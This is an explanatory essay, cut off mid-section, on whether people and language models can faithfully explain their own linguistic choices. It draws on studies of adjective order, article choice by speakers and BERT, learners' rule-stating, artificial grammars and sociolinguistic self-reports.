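# Explaining linguistic judgements: what speakers and language models can report about their own choices

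## The difference between judging well and explaining a judgement

A linguistic judgement is a choice or verdict about language, such as an English speaker's preference for "a small wooden table" over "a wooden small table". Fluent speakers make such judgements all day, mostly without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make many of them as well as people do. Explaining why one made a judgement is a separate ability. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have long argued over how well people can explain their own judgements, and AI researchers have more recently begun to ask the same about models.

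Someone accounting for the order of "small" and "wooden" could have any of three aims. They could predict the order by saying in advance which one a speaker will use. They could give a rationale, an intelligible account of the choice, such as "English puts adjectives of size before adjectives of material." Or they could explain the order by identifying what produced it in the person who used it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates these claims and argues that each needs its own evidence. Wang writes about language models as accounts of human decisions, such as choices between gambles, but the distinction applies fairly easily to wording too.

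Researchers test a predictor by its accuracy on choices it has not seen before. They test a rationale by whether readers find it clear, plausible or in line with linguistic theory. Neither test shows what produced the choice. A program could have two parts, one that guesses word order by counting phrases on the web and another that attaches a suitable sentence from a grammar book to the guess. The program would predict well and its rationales would satisfy a teacher, yet the grammar-book sentence would have played no part in the guess. Wang objects that this kind of program could pass the evaluations used in much current work, so passing them does not show that a system has explained its choices.

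An explanation has to name its target and then beat its rivals. There are at least three candidates for what lies behind "small wooden table":

- The speaker has a general habit of putting size before material.
- The speaker has met "small wooden" so often that it comes out as a block.
- The speaker tends to put the shorter word first.

All three explanations predict the same phrase, and each would make a sensible rationale. Their predictions differ for "an enormous tin trombone". The size habit still predicts "enormous tin", the preference for putting short words first predicts "tin enormous", and the stock-phrase account predicts neither, because hardly anyone has heard either version. Wang calls this kind of evidence bridge evidence, and adds that it supports a rationale only for the cases tested. A good result with the trombone phrase would support a claim about size and material adjectives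 in the speakers who took part, but not about the rest of English grammar. A rationale that has not yet been tested this way can still be useful as a hypothesis.

The question "why?" is also ambiguous, which matters when a model answers it. A chatbot that replies "size comes before material" might be describing English, what goes on in human speakers, or what goes on in itself. The reply could be right about English and wrong about the other two.

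### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model, in the technical sense, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing*, the field's standard textbook, with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in their figure gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a sentence, the software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

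The calculation starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, each layer adds two things to the list at each position. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at that position on their own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step (leaving out a rescaling operation) as

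$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the numbers after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the numbers once attention has added its share. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer the network converts them into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

So a model prefers "a small wooden table" in the sense that this arithmetic gives the phrase a higher probability than "a wooden small table". The arithmetic doesn't have to use a stated rule like "size precedes material", and nobody typed one in as an instruction. The weights, the fixed numbers that determine the calculation, come from training. The network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure shifts the weights a little towards the right answer. Even developers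 can't easily tell what the weights do by looking at them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as spread over billions of computations for every word and "inscrutable to us". Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include a grammar rule, but the same arithmetic produces each word of it.

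A model may have learned grammatical structure even if it states no rule. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that models learn non-trivial grammatical structure from text. Something in the activations could work much as the adjective rule would. Futrell and Mahowald also point out that word frequency, length and plausibility, along with grammar, affect both the probability a model gives a sentence and people's judgements of it, which makes it harder to use probability to measure grammatical knowledge.

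Older AI programs could more easily be made to explain their outputs. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, ran on explicit rules. Barez and colleagues contrast such systems, which can present the rule they executed, with language models, whose computation is highly nonlinear. When a user asks a language model for its reason, the model produces more text by the same process of predicting tokens, with the question now part of the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. The design of the network doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because attention carries information forward from earlier positions. A trace of how the model settled on "small wooden" could in principle reach the later explanation, though only experiments can settle whether it does.

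### Implicit and explicit knowledge of a language

People, too, put adjectives in order without consulting a rule. Researchers on language learning distinguish explicit knowledge of a rule, which a person can state, from implicit knowledge. *Implicit Knowledge Acquisition and Potential Challenges*, a study of advanced learners of English, collects definitions by Rod Ellis and others that describe implicit knowledge as intuitive, automatic and impossible for the speaker to put into words. Observers infer it from how consistently the person speaks.

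A four-year-old who says "small wooden table" has implicit knowledge of adjective order but has never heard of adjectives. An adult learner may be able to recite the textbook order (opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material) and still get it wrong in conversation. Adult native speakers are more like the child. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the psychological literature, most people cannot describe most of the grammatical rules they use in their native language.

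Linguists work on the assumption that speakers can judge sentences well without being able to explain their judgements. Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, including false starts and changes of plan. In Chomsky's account, a linguist, like a child learning to talk, must use performance to work out the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. Linguists can't just ask speakers for the rules, because speakers can't state them.

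The mental basis of the difference is less clear. Psychologists often connect it with two memory systems, declarative memory for facts ("knowledge that") and procedural memory for skills ("knowledge how"). *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* reports the prevailing view that procedural memory supports grammar while declarative memory supports vocabulary. Llompart and Dąbrowska (2020), in *Explicit but Not Implicit Memory Predicts Ultimate Attainment in the Native Language*, give reason to doubt that native-language ability depends on implicit memory in such a simple way. Whether or not the prevailing view is right, using a rule is different from being able to state it.

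The distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge partly applies to models too. When a model explains why it wrote "small wooden", it may draw on the grammar books, teaching websites and forum answers it has learned from, rather than on whatever made it choose that order. A professor of grammar can likewise give the textbook account of their own speech, whether or not it describes what happened in their head. But psychologists define implicit knowledge partly by what the speaker is conscious of, and for a model we can only ask what it can put into words.

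### Faithful and grounded reports

A self-report is what a person or a model says about its own states, rules or reasons, such as "I put size first because it sounded more natural." "English puts size first" is a claim about the language, so it isn't a self-report. The simplest question about a self-report is whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the speaker or model behaves or decides. Plausibility is a separate property, which Herrewijnen and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation looks or how well it fits human reasoning. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation that led to those decisions.

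Some researchers use "faithful" more narrowly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to name the true causal factors. The explanation should mention a word added to the input if, and only if, adding it changes the model's decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. An explanation could pass that test without naming a cause, since a good description of someone's habits helps predict what they will do even if it gets the reasons wrong.

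A report can be faithful by luck, or because the speaker learned the right explanation from a book. Ruling out these cases requires a further condition, that the report causally depend on what it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls this condition grounding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same condition and states it as a test of whether changing the property would change the report.

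Suppose a model writes "I put size adjectives before material adjectives", and its output follows that order. The report is then faithful. But the model may have written it only because grammar websites state the rule. In one of Lindsey's examples, a model correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because training supplied the phrase. Suppose an engineer then alters the network so that it writes "wooden small table". If the model still writes the same sentence about itself, the report was never grounded, because the model would have written it whichever order it used.

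A self-report that is both faithful and grounded is a reasonable minimum for introspection, though philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what else introspection requires. One traditional requirement is privileged access, which means having information about one's own states that an outsider with the same evidence could not get as easily. A man who records himself for a week and concludes that he always puts size first may be right, but he has no privileged access, because a friend with the recordings could have told him. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this requirement into a comparison between models. A model with privileged access to its internal state should report on that state better than another model does from the same prompt and text. Barez and colleagues judge from the results so far that models can have such access on certain tasks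 under favourable conditions, but that it is neither universal nor reliable.

Confabulation is a sincere account of one's own behaviour that is not grounded. The person giving the account usually doesn't know that anything is wrong with it. For a model, "sincere" can mean little more than that nothing in the situation calls for deception. Lindsey points out that training text is full of people describing their inner lives, so a model can write as if it were looking inward whether or not it is. A confabulation can also happen to be true, as the sentence about adjectives was before the engineer intervened, which makes confabulation hard to catch by checking reports against behaviour alone.

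### What a fair comparison needs

If asked why the adjectives in "small wooden table" go in that order, a current chatbot will probably produce a tidy paragraph on adjective order with further examples, while a native speaker is likely to say "it just sounds right". The chatbot gives a much better rationale, but this doesn't show that it knows more about the source of its own choice, since it might have written the same paragraph if something other than the rules it describes had decided the order. The speaker's answer may even be the more faithful report, if they really did choose the phrase by ear.

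It would be just as hasty to dismiss the model's account because it might be confabulated, while taking people at their word. Wang considers the view that human reports are also selective and often made up after the fact, so the same failing should not disqualify models. Wang replies that this calls for more caution about both, since cognitive scientists already treat what people say about their reasons as data that needs checking, and have never had grounds to treat it as a direct view of causes. That seems right, and it means the burden of proof is the same for the speaker and the chatbot.

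Researchers check the explanations of people and models in different ways, however. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish evidence about what a model does, what information its activations encode, and whether the model uses that information. To test whether the information is used, researchers intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes. This requires access to the network's internals, so it has mostly been done with small models and narrow tasks. With people, experimenters work mainly from the outside. They can change something that affects a person's choice, preferably without the person noticing, and see whether the reason the person gives also changes.

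## Choosing between "a", "the" and no article in English

To use a phrase like "small wooden table" in a sentence, an English speaker usually has to choose between "a small wooden table" and "the small wooden table" or, in the plural, between "the small wooden tables" and "small wooden tables". Linguists often treat the last form as having a zero article, written Ø. Native speakers make this choice constantly and with little effort, but mostly can't state the rules behind it. Linguists have had great trouble writing those rules down, and articles are one of the hardest parts of English for people whose first language, such as Turkish or Polish, has no articles.

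Articles suit a comparison between people and models because there are only three possible answers, and both can do the same exercise of filling in an article removed from a real text.

### How far speakers agree

In *Ruled by Construal?*, Romain, Hanzlíková and colleagues (2024) gave this exercise to 181 native speakers. Each person read four short online articles from a pool of twelve, a sentence or two at a time, and chose "a/an", "the" or nothing for each gap. The twelve texts had 171 gaps in total, and between 57 and 64 people answered each one.

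Agreement varied from gap to gap. One text described a cheating student who sent "___ army of male students" to sit his exams, and all 61 people who read it chose "a/an". Another mentioned "arguments about McCarthyism and ___ alleged Remainer bias in academia" (a Remainer is someone who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union). For this gap, 46% chose "the" and 37% chose "an", the word in the original text. The other 17% must have chosen no article, the only remaining option.

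To measure how divided people were, Romain and colleagues used entropy, a quantity from information theory. If $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer. With three options, it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$, when each option gets a third of the answers. For the Remainer sentence, the terms are 0.515 for "the", 0.531 for "an" and 0.435 for no article, which add up to about 1.48 bits. The published value is 1.4856. The difference comes from rounding the percentages, since 29, 23 and 11 answers out of 63 give the published value exactly. This group was almost as divided as three options allow, even though "the" had a clear lead.

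Entropy in this sense describes a group, so a value of 1.48 could come from 63 people who all hesitated or from three camps who each felt sure. Across the whole survey, about 80% of answers matched the most popular answer for that gap, and the gaps differed from one another much more than the people did. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from certain contexts, not from a few eccentric speakers. In 29 of the 171 gaps, the most popular answer wasn't the article the author had used.

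Romain and colleagues explain the splits by construal, a term from cognitive linguistics for a speaker's freedom to present the same situation in different ways. With articles, much of that freedom lies in hearer knowledge, or whether the speaker treats the listener or reader as already knowing what the noun refers to. A writer would choose "the alleged Remainer bias" if they thought readers had heard all about pro-Remain academics, and "an" if they thought it would be news to them. Another text mentioned a new study on alcohol and then, two sentences later, "___ study, published in the Journal of Public Health". 57% of people chose "a" and 43% chose "the", depending, on their account, on whether they took it to be the same study. People agreed more when the noun clearly referred to a specific thing, with a mean entropy of about 0.54 in those contexts and about 0.75 in the others.

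The construal account is plausible, and it is hard to think of a better one for the alcohol study. But nobody asked the respondents why they chose the articles they did. *Ruled by Construal?* (2023), a summary for general readers by the research group Out of Our Minds, says that people given the same context choose differently because "it depends on how they construe this context". The only evidence of how a person construed the context is the article they chose, so that choice can't also confirm the explanation. A respondent might have left out the article before "alleged Remainer bias" simply because "McCarthyism" doesn't have one. An experimenter could separate these accounts by telling some respondents that the readers are academics and others that the readers are foreign tourists, then checking whether the two groups choose differently.

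### What BERT's choices showed in 2022

Tayyar Madabushi, Divjak and Milin (2022), in *Abstraction not Memory*, gave a very similar exercise to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Unlike a chatbot, BERT reads the words after a gap as well as those before it. They tested BERT Large, which has 340 million weights. That is tiny by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

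The texts came from the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken British English. Because a zero article is not visible in text, the researchers ran a script that inserted a symbol wherever its rules called for one. They then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further for this task) on 150,000 examples from the corpus. For the test, they used about 2,400 gaps, each with a sentence of context on either side, and paid five native speakers to fill each gap. They compared BERT with four of the five annotators and kept the fifth as a control.

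Raw percentages of agreement would mislead here, because two people who both write "the" most of the time will often agree by chance. The researchers used the phi coefficient, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for this. For the article "the", sort the gaps by whether each of two parties chose "the". Let $n_{11}$ be the number where both did, $n_{00}$ the number where neither did, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers where only one did. Then

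$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Phi is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement and −1 for perfect disagreement. If two readers each choose "the" in 50 out of 100 gaps, and 40 of those gaps are the same, they agree on 80% of the gaps, but phi is only 0.6.

BERT's agreement with the original text was 0.631 for "the", 0.658 for "a/an" and 0.731 for the zero article, compared with 0.553, 0.589 and 0.590 for the four annotators together. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that BERT outperformed humans, which is true if the task is to recover the word the original author wrote, but the survey found that this isn't always the word most readers would choose. BERT's agreement with the fifth annotator is more impressive. Its phi was 0.488, 0.573 and 0.514 for the three articles, almost the same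 as that of the other four annotators (0.490, 0.578 and 0.515).

The researchers grouped the gaps by how many of the four annotators agreed, leaving out ties, and the argument about abstraction is based on the results.

| Annotators who agreed | Gaps | BERT with annotators: the, a/an, zero | BERT with original text: the, a/an, zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 984 | 0.810, 0.869, 0.792 | 0.738, 0.777, 0.755 |
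| Three | 886 | 0.545, 0.617, 0.626 | 0.605, 0.639, 0.719 |
| Two | 168 | 0.227, 0.468, 0.390 | 0.501, 0.549, 0.692 |

When all four people agreed, BERT's answers were closer to theirs than to the corpus it had learned from, but when they disagreed, its answers were closer to the corpus. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues had expected its answers to be closer to the corpus in both cases. They infer that BERT had formed a high-level generalisation about articles, something like a native speaker's intuition, rather than memorising their use.

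The first row does count against the idea that the model is reciting the author's sentences. If it were, it would answer "a" where the author wrote "a", even when all four readers chose "the". But a model that had only tallied which article usually appears in similar surroundings would also answer "the", because one author's odd choice barely affects a tally. Low agreement in the lower rows is expected, because when only two of four people agree, the majority answer is close to arbitrary and nobody can match it consistently. In those same gaps, BERT recovered the author's "the" much better than the annotators did (0.501 against 0.280), as one would expect if it had retained something of how this corpus uses particular phrases.

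Other features of the design limit the comparison with people. BERT was trained on 150,000 examples of the script's zero articles, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think this probably explains its large lead on them. The annotators had a page of instructions. BERT was also fine-tuned on the corpus that supplied the right answers, while the annotators had no practice on it. About 30% of the test gaps were chosen because a smaller version of BERT had got them wrong, so the scores don't describe performance on ordinary text. The study also collected no explanations, since the annotators only ticked a box and the fine-tuned BERT could output only labels.

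### Memory and generalisation in newer studies

*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about German. German articles vary with gender and case, and the same form can serve several combinations of the two. "Der" goes with a masculine subject ("der Mann", the man) and with a feminine indirect object ("der Frau", to the woman). A model that worked strictly by gender and case would treat these as separate choices that produce the same word.

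Drechsel and colleagues studied six models with up to about three billion weights. They worked out which changes to the weights would push a model from one article to another in a single grammatical setting, then checked what else those changes affected. In one German version of BERT, a change meant to replace "der" with "die" for masculine subjects also raised the probability of "die" in feminine settings where "der" was correct for a different reason. Settings with the same pair of articles also shared many of the 1,000 weights most involved. For the two most similar settings in each group, the overlap averaged 75% to 90%, compared with 39% in a control group whose settings had no articles in common. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

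The overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even a model that determined gender and case by a perfect rule would need some mechanism for producing "die" instead of "der", and it could use the same mechanism every time. The spillover into unrelated settings is harder to reconcile with such a rule, but most of the shifts were under one percentage point, and the largest model showed less spillover. Given these results and the BERT study, models most likely use a mixture of general patterns and stored phrases, but nobody has measured the proportions.

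A model can also score highly without following the conversation. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) tested 45 language models on recorded conversations between twelve English-speaking children aged two to three and their mothers. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, each model received the dialogue up to that point and chose between the two. In the highest score highlighted in the paper, the model's choice matched the child's 89.8% of the time.

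They then looked at cases where one speaker repeats a noun the other has just used. Sometimes the article has to change, as when a mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?" and the child answers "That's the itch over there," but often it has to stay the same. Adults talking to each other change it about 21.5% of the time, and the children changed it 22.6% of the time. Two models trained on about 10 million words, roughly what such a child has heard, would have changed it about 43% of the time. These models had learned that "the" and "a" can both go with almost any noun, but they seem to have made little use of what the speakers had already established, although reflecting this is a large part of an article's function.

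Only two of the 45 models passed both this test and a test of how freely they combined articles with nouns, and both were trained on far more text than a child hears. The model with the 89.8% match narrowly failed the conversation test at 24.7%, while one of the two that passed scored 23.9%. A model passed if it showed no statistically significant difference from adults across twelve children's recordings, so a small difference in score could decide the result. The models trained on child-sized amounts of text failed much more clearly. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested no model with a billion weights or more, so their results don't cover the systems behind current chatbots.

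### The linguists' reconstruction

Linguists have also tried to write down the rule these choices follow. Divjak, Romain and Milin (2023), in *From their point of view*, took 2,200 passages from the British National Corpus and labelled one noun phrase in each by hand. They recorded whether the hearer could be expected to know the referent (the thing the noun refers to), whether the referent was specific, and whether the noun was singular or plural, countable or uncountable, and with or without modifiers. After excluding idioms and other fixed expressions, they gave 1,768 cases to a program that builds a decision tree by picking, at each step, the label that best separates the articles.

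The program put hearer knowledge at the top of the tree. If the hearer knows the referent and it is specific, the tree predicts "the", as in "the cooker" during a kitchen tour. If the hearer knows the referent but it isn't specific, singular countable nouns still take "the", uncountable nouns such as "death" mostly take no article, and plurals usually take no article in writing but "the" in speech. If the hearer doesn't know the referent, singular countable nouns take "a", uncountable nouns mostly take no article, and plurals take none.

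This tree classifies 94.6% of the cases correctly. (Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues quote 93%, from an earlier manuscript.) Always answering "the" would be correct in 44% of them. The tree's accuracy is high for a part of grammar that textbooks usually present as long lists of special uses.

Unlike BERT or a learner, though, the tree is given a label for whether the hearer knows the referent. An annotator has already done the hard part by reading the passage and making that judgement. Romain and colleagues found this judgement the most open to construal, so the best predictor of the article is something on which competent speakers can differ. Divjak and colleagues required the label to be supported by the context, not by the article itself. Still, an annotator who can see "the" in a sentence may find it easier to believe that the hearer knew the referent.

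Divjak and colleagues don't present the tree as a model of the mind. They say that a calculation made after all the data are in is not how native speakers choose articles. To get closer to that, they ran a simulation in which each label, such as "known to hearer" or "plural", has a weight for each article, and the weights change after every sentence. For each label present, the change is

$$\Delta w = 0.01 \times (y - s)$$

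where $y$ is 1 if the article occurred and 0 if it didn't, and $s$ is the total weight of the labels present. If those labels already gave "the" a total of 0.6 and "the" occurred, each would gain 0.004. Over the 1,768 sentences, "the" came to depend mainly on hearer knowledge. "A" depended on three labels (unknown to the hearer, singular and countable), and the zero article on a larger number, many of them weak. The simulation makes it more believable that people could learn the system from experience. But it started from the same handmade labels, so it can't show that people learn from those distinctions in the first place.

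### What a speaker's reason would look like

Romain and colleagues give the example of researchers who write that they analysed their data in R, "the widely used software environment for statistics". "The" suits readers who already know R. For readers who may not, the researchers could have written "a widely used software environment".

Suppose the writer chose "the" and, when asked why, says "I was writing for statisticians, and they all know R." This is a good rationale, and it uses the factor that Divjak and colleagues put at the top of their tree. The writer is also well placed to know part of it, since people generally know whom they are writing for. But the belief that readers know R may not be why the writer chose "the". The writer may have read "R, the widely used software environment" in a dozen other papers and reproduced it without thinking about anyone's knowledge. If the same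 writer had to describe R to a group of novelists, they should switch to "a" if their choice depends on what they believe readers know, but they would probably keep "the" if they are repeating a stock phrase.

Chatbots can also produce explanations of this sort. In *Teaching and Technology*, an undergraduate thesis, Hong (2026) had ChatGPT diagnose mistakes with "the" in the English writing of Turkish university students. ChatGPT's explanations were largely accurate, though it had trouble telling real mistakes from idiomatic phrases. But it was explaining English and other people's errors, not how it chooses its own articles.

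As with "small wooden table", speakers could produce the same words by following a rule or by recalling a stock phrase. In the survey, 97% of people chose "the" before "general population". The decision tree would presumably predict "the" too, since readers can be expected to know what the general population is. But Romain and colleagues found that about nine in ten uses of "general population" in a large news corpus come with "the", and they suggest that the whole expression may be close to a fixed phrase. More sentences like this would raise the decision tree's score without showing whether speakers consider what the reader knows or recall the whole expression.

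Children of two and three already seem to have something more general than a list of stored phrases. Vázquez Martínez and Yang counted how many of the nouns each child used with "the" or "a" appeared with both. The average was 25%, and a child who combined articles and nouns freely would be expected to score about 24%. The expected score is low because most nouns in any recording turn up just once or twice, and most appear more often with one article than the other, even in adult speech. A low score therefore doesn't have to mean that children have memorised "the bathroom" and "a bath" as units. But the result is about their speech as a whole, and doesn't show how a child came to say "the bathroom" on any particular occasion.

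## What speakers can say about their own grammar and speech

Green and Hecht (1992) gave 300 German learners of English and 50 pupils at an English comprehensive school twelve sentences such as "As you know lives my aunt on a farm", each with one underlined mistake. Unlike the people who filled in missing articles, these participants had to state the rule as well as correct the mistake.

Ayliff (2006) reports in *An Exploration of Explicit and Implicit Learning of Rules* that the English pupils corrected 96% of the mistakes but gave an acceptable rule only 42% of the time. The German learners corrected 78% of the mistakes and stated 46% of the rules on average, but their results varied widely. Pupils at non-academic German schools corrected 33% of the mistakes and stated 7% of the rules. German university students corrected 97% of the mistakes, about as many as the English pupils, and stated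 85% of the rules, twice as many as the English pupils.

Green and Hecht marked the pupils' rules leniently, so strict marking doesn't explain the low score. They accepted rules with no technical terms and rules with the wrong ones, such as "*a* if the subject does not begin with a vowel". They even accepted the claim that the present tense expresses an action completed in the past, because the learner's correction showed that this was a slip.

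Ayliff repeated the test with 264 students at a South African university. The 27 native speakers among them corrected 95% of the mistakes and stated 23% of the rules. Nobody in the group that included these native speakers could state the rule for three of the twelve sentences, one of which contained "I know the farmer for a long time". Yet 81% of the group corrected even the sentence they found hardest.

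### Missing knowledge or missing terminology

A speaker who changes "I know" to "I've known" may understand that the acquaintance began in the past and still continues, without knowing the term "present perfect". Another may have learned the rule at school and half forgotten it. In either case, a blank answer would make the speaker seem to know less than they do.

Ayliff (2006), in *Knowledge Sources in L2 Learning*, tested how much this matters. Students corrected twenty sentences and wrote down the rules, then received the same sentences with a list of 50 rules to choose from. The 60 students who had passed English as a first language at school, only 27 of whom were native speakers, corrected 94% of the mistakes. They stated 24% of the rules, but picked out 51% of them from the list. The 204 students who had passed English as a second language corrected 69%, also stated 24%, and picked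 out 41%.

So the objection is partly right. A student guessing at random from 50 rules would be right about 2% of the time, and the first-language group did far better than that. But although they corrected 93% of the sentences, they failed to identify about half the rules, even with the wording in front of them. Some may not have understood the terms on the list, and a list in everyday language might have raised the score further.

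Ayliff goes further and suggests that the students recognised the rule they had applied when they made the correction, but their choice from the list can't show that. In one sentence, a man "was arrested by an policeman". A student can change "an" to "a" because "an policeman" sounds wrong, then look for the entry about "a" and "an" and pick it. The choice shows only that the student can match a rule to a correction. When students in the first-language group gave a wrong rule or none in the first test, they still corrected the sentence 92% of the time.

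Foreign learners may depend on rules more than these results suggest. In *Explicit vs. Implicit L2 Grammar Knowledge in Written Error Correction*, Scheffler and Cinciała point out that underlining a mistake makes the answer easy to guess, especially when there are only two options, such as "something" and "anything". They gave 150 Polish learners sentences with no underlining, some of which had no mistake. The learners corrected only 49% of the mistakes and stated 41% of the rules. Only 21% of their successful corrections came without a correct rule.

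Scheffler and Cinciała also measured how closely knowing a rule went with making the correction, using phi, the chance-corrected measure of agreement from the BERT study. Phi ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 in their three groups, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 in Green and Hecht's German groups. Part of that difference arises because phi can't reach its maximum when the two success rates differ. The German university students got 97% of the corrections and 85% of the rules right, so their phi could not have exceeded about 0.42, even if they had lacked the rule for every correction they failed. Still, the Polish results make it hard to argue that learners correct mostly by feel.

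A Polish learner of English gave the rule that "if" cannot be followed by "will". The rule is false, since "If you will follow me" is fine, but it may well accurately describe how the learner corrected "If you will have any problems". Checking a rule against a grammar book doesn't show whether the learner used it.

Scheffler and Cinciała did not test native speakers, who they thought would have no gaps in their knowledge to fill by guessing. That seems reasonable, and it means their study does not challenge the results for Green and Hecht's English pupils or Ayliff's native speakers.

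### Artificial grammars

Native speakers pick up their grammar over many years, so nobody can check exactly what they have learned or how. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing a small grammar for strings of letters. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each arrow labelled with a letter, and any route from the entrance to the exit spells a permitted string. Participants memorise permitted strings, such as MTV and VXRR, for what they believe is a memory experiment. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings into those that follow the rules, such as VXTTV, and those that break them, such as VXX.

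People typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%, but they can say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the structure of the grammar unconsciously.

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, disagreed. They asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and found that these marks were enough to predict the judgements. They argued that people judged by conscious rules of their own, each covering only a few cases and many of them partly wrong. Reber and colleagues replied that participants had come up with the rules after judging, because they were required to mark something. According to a review by Sawyer (1996), *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA*, Dulany and colleagues then used a computer simulation to show that guessed justifications would have been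 much less accurate. This counts against pure guesswork, but a person could also find an accurate reason after judging by looking at the string again.

People may not have learned an abstract grammar that they could report. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) had some participants study only a list of the letter pairs that occur in the strings. Their judgements were no different from those of participants who had studied whole strings.

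Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, first asked participants to describe every rule and strategy they had used. The researchers then applied those rules to the test strings, but the rules did not account for how well the participants had judged. Participants' answers did account for it when the researchers showed them the beginning of a string and asked which letters could come next. Someone could therefore know that R may follow VX without thinking to mention it when asked for "the rules". As with Ayliff's list, specific questions brought out knowledge that an open question missed, so a poor answer to "What rule did you use?" is weak evidence that the knowledge is unconscious.

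### Reporting norms instead of usage

Saying which of two pronunciations one normally uses should be easier than stating a grammatical rule, which requires generalising over many sentences. Many New Yorkers in the 1960s left out the "r" in words like "guard", although pronouncing it carried more prestige. In that decade, the linguist William Labov asked New Yorkers which pronunciation they normally used and compared their answers with recordings of their speech.

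The figures appear in Trudgill (1972), *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich*. Labov counted people as r-users if they pronounced more than 30% of these r's in formal speech. Of the r-users, 79% said they normally pronounced the "r", but so did 62% of the others. A New Yorker's claim to pronounce it was therefore very weak evidence that they did, since r-users were only about 1.3 times as likely as the others to make the claim.

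Labov (2006), in *Self-evaluation and linguistic security*, concludes that people who describe their own speech are mostly reporting their norms of correctness, without intending to deceive. He suggests that speakers hear the norm they are aiming at instead of the sound they make. New Yorkers in the same survey reacted very consistently to these features in other people's speech, which is separate evidence for the norm. It is less certain that they misheard themselves, because someone who heard their own speech correctly but took the question to be about how they speak at their best would give the same answer.

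Trudgill used a similar test in Norwich, in eastern England. About 30 people heard words in two or more pronunciations and marked the one closest to their own. Trudgill compared their choices with their casual speech. People who claimed a more prestigious pronunciation than they used were over-reporting, and people who claimed a less prestigious one were under-reporting.

| Sound in | Men: over, under, accurate | Women: over, under, accurate |
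|---|---|---|
| tune | 0%, 6%, 94% | 29%, 7%, 64% |
| ear | 22%, 50%, 28% | 68%, 14%, 18% |
| road | 12%, 54%, 34% | 25%, 18%, 57% |
| gate | 22%, 28%, 50% | 43%, 0%, 57% |

Women mostly over-reported, while men more often under-reported. Simply mishearing the recordings would not explain this difference, because men and women should then have made much the same errors. Trudgill argues that the men privately valued working-class speech but would not say so openly, and he calls this covert prestige. Many people in the survey called their own speech bad and said they would like to improve it, but some admitted when pressed that their friends and family would think them foolish or disloyal if they did.

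The sample was so small that a single answer could shift these percentages by several points, and only a handful of words represented each sound. The evidence for covert prestige is also more circular than the evidence for the New York norm, because it comes largely from the same inaccurate reports that covert prestige is supposed to explain. But even if Trudgill's explanation is wrong, the reports were still inaccurate. Only 18% of the women correctly reported how they said words like "ear", which they must have said thousands of times.

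### Sounds that speakers call the same but pronounce differently

The vowels in "ferry" and "furry" sound similar in Philadelphia. Some people there pronounce the words identically and others clearly distinguish them. A third group say the words sound the same but pronounce them differently. Labov, Karen and Miller (1991), in *Near-mergers and the suspension of phonemic contrast*, call this a near-merger. They found it in six of 21 Philadelphians by measuring the second formant, a resonance of the vocal tract that helps to distinguish vowels.

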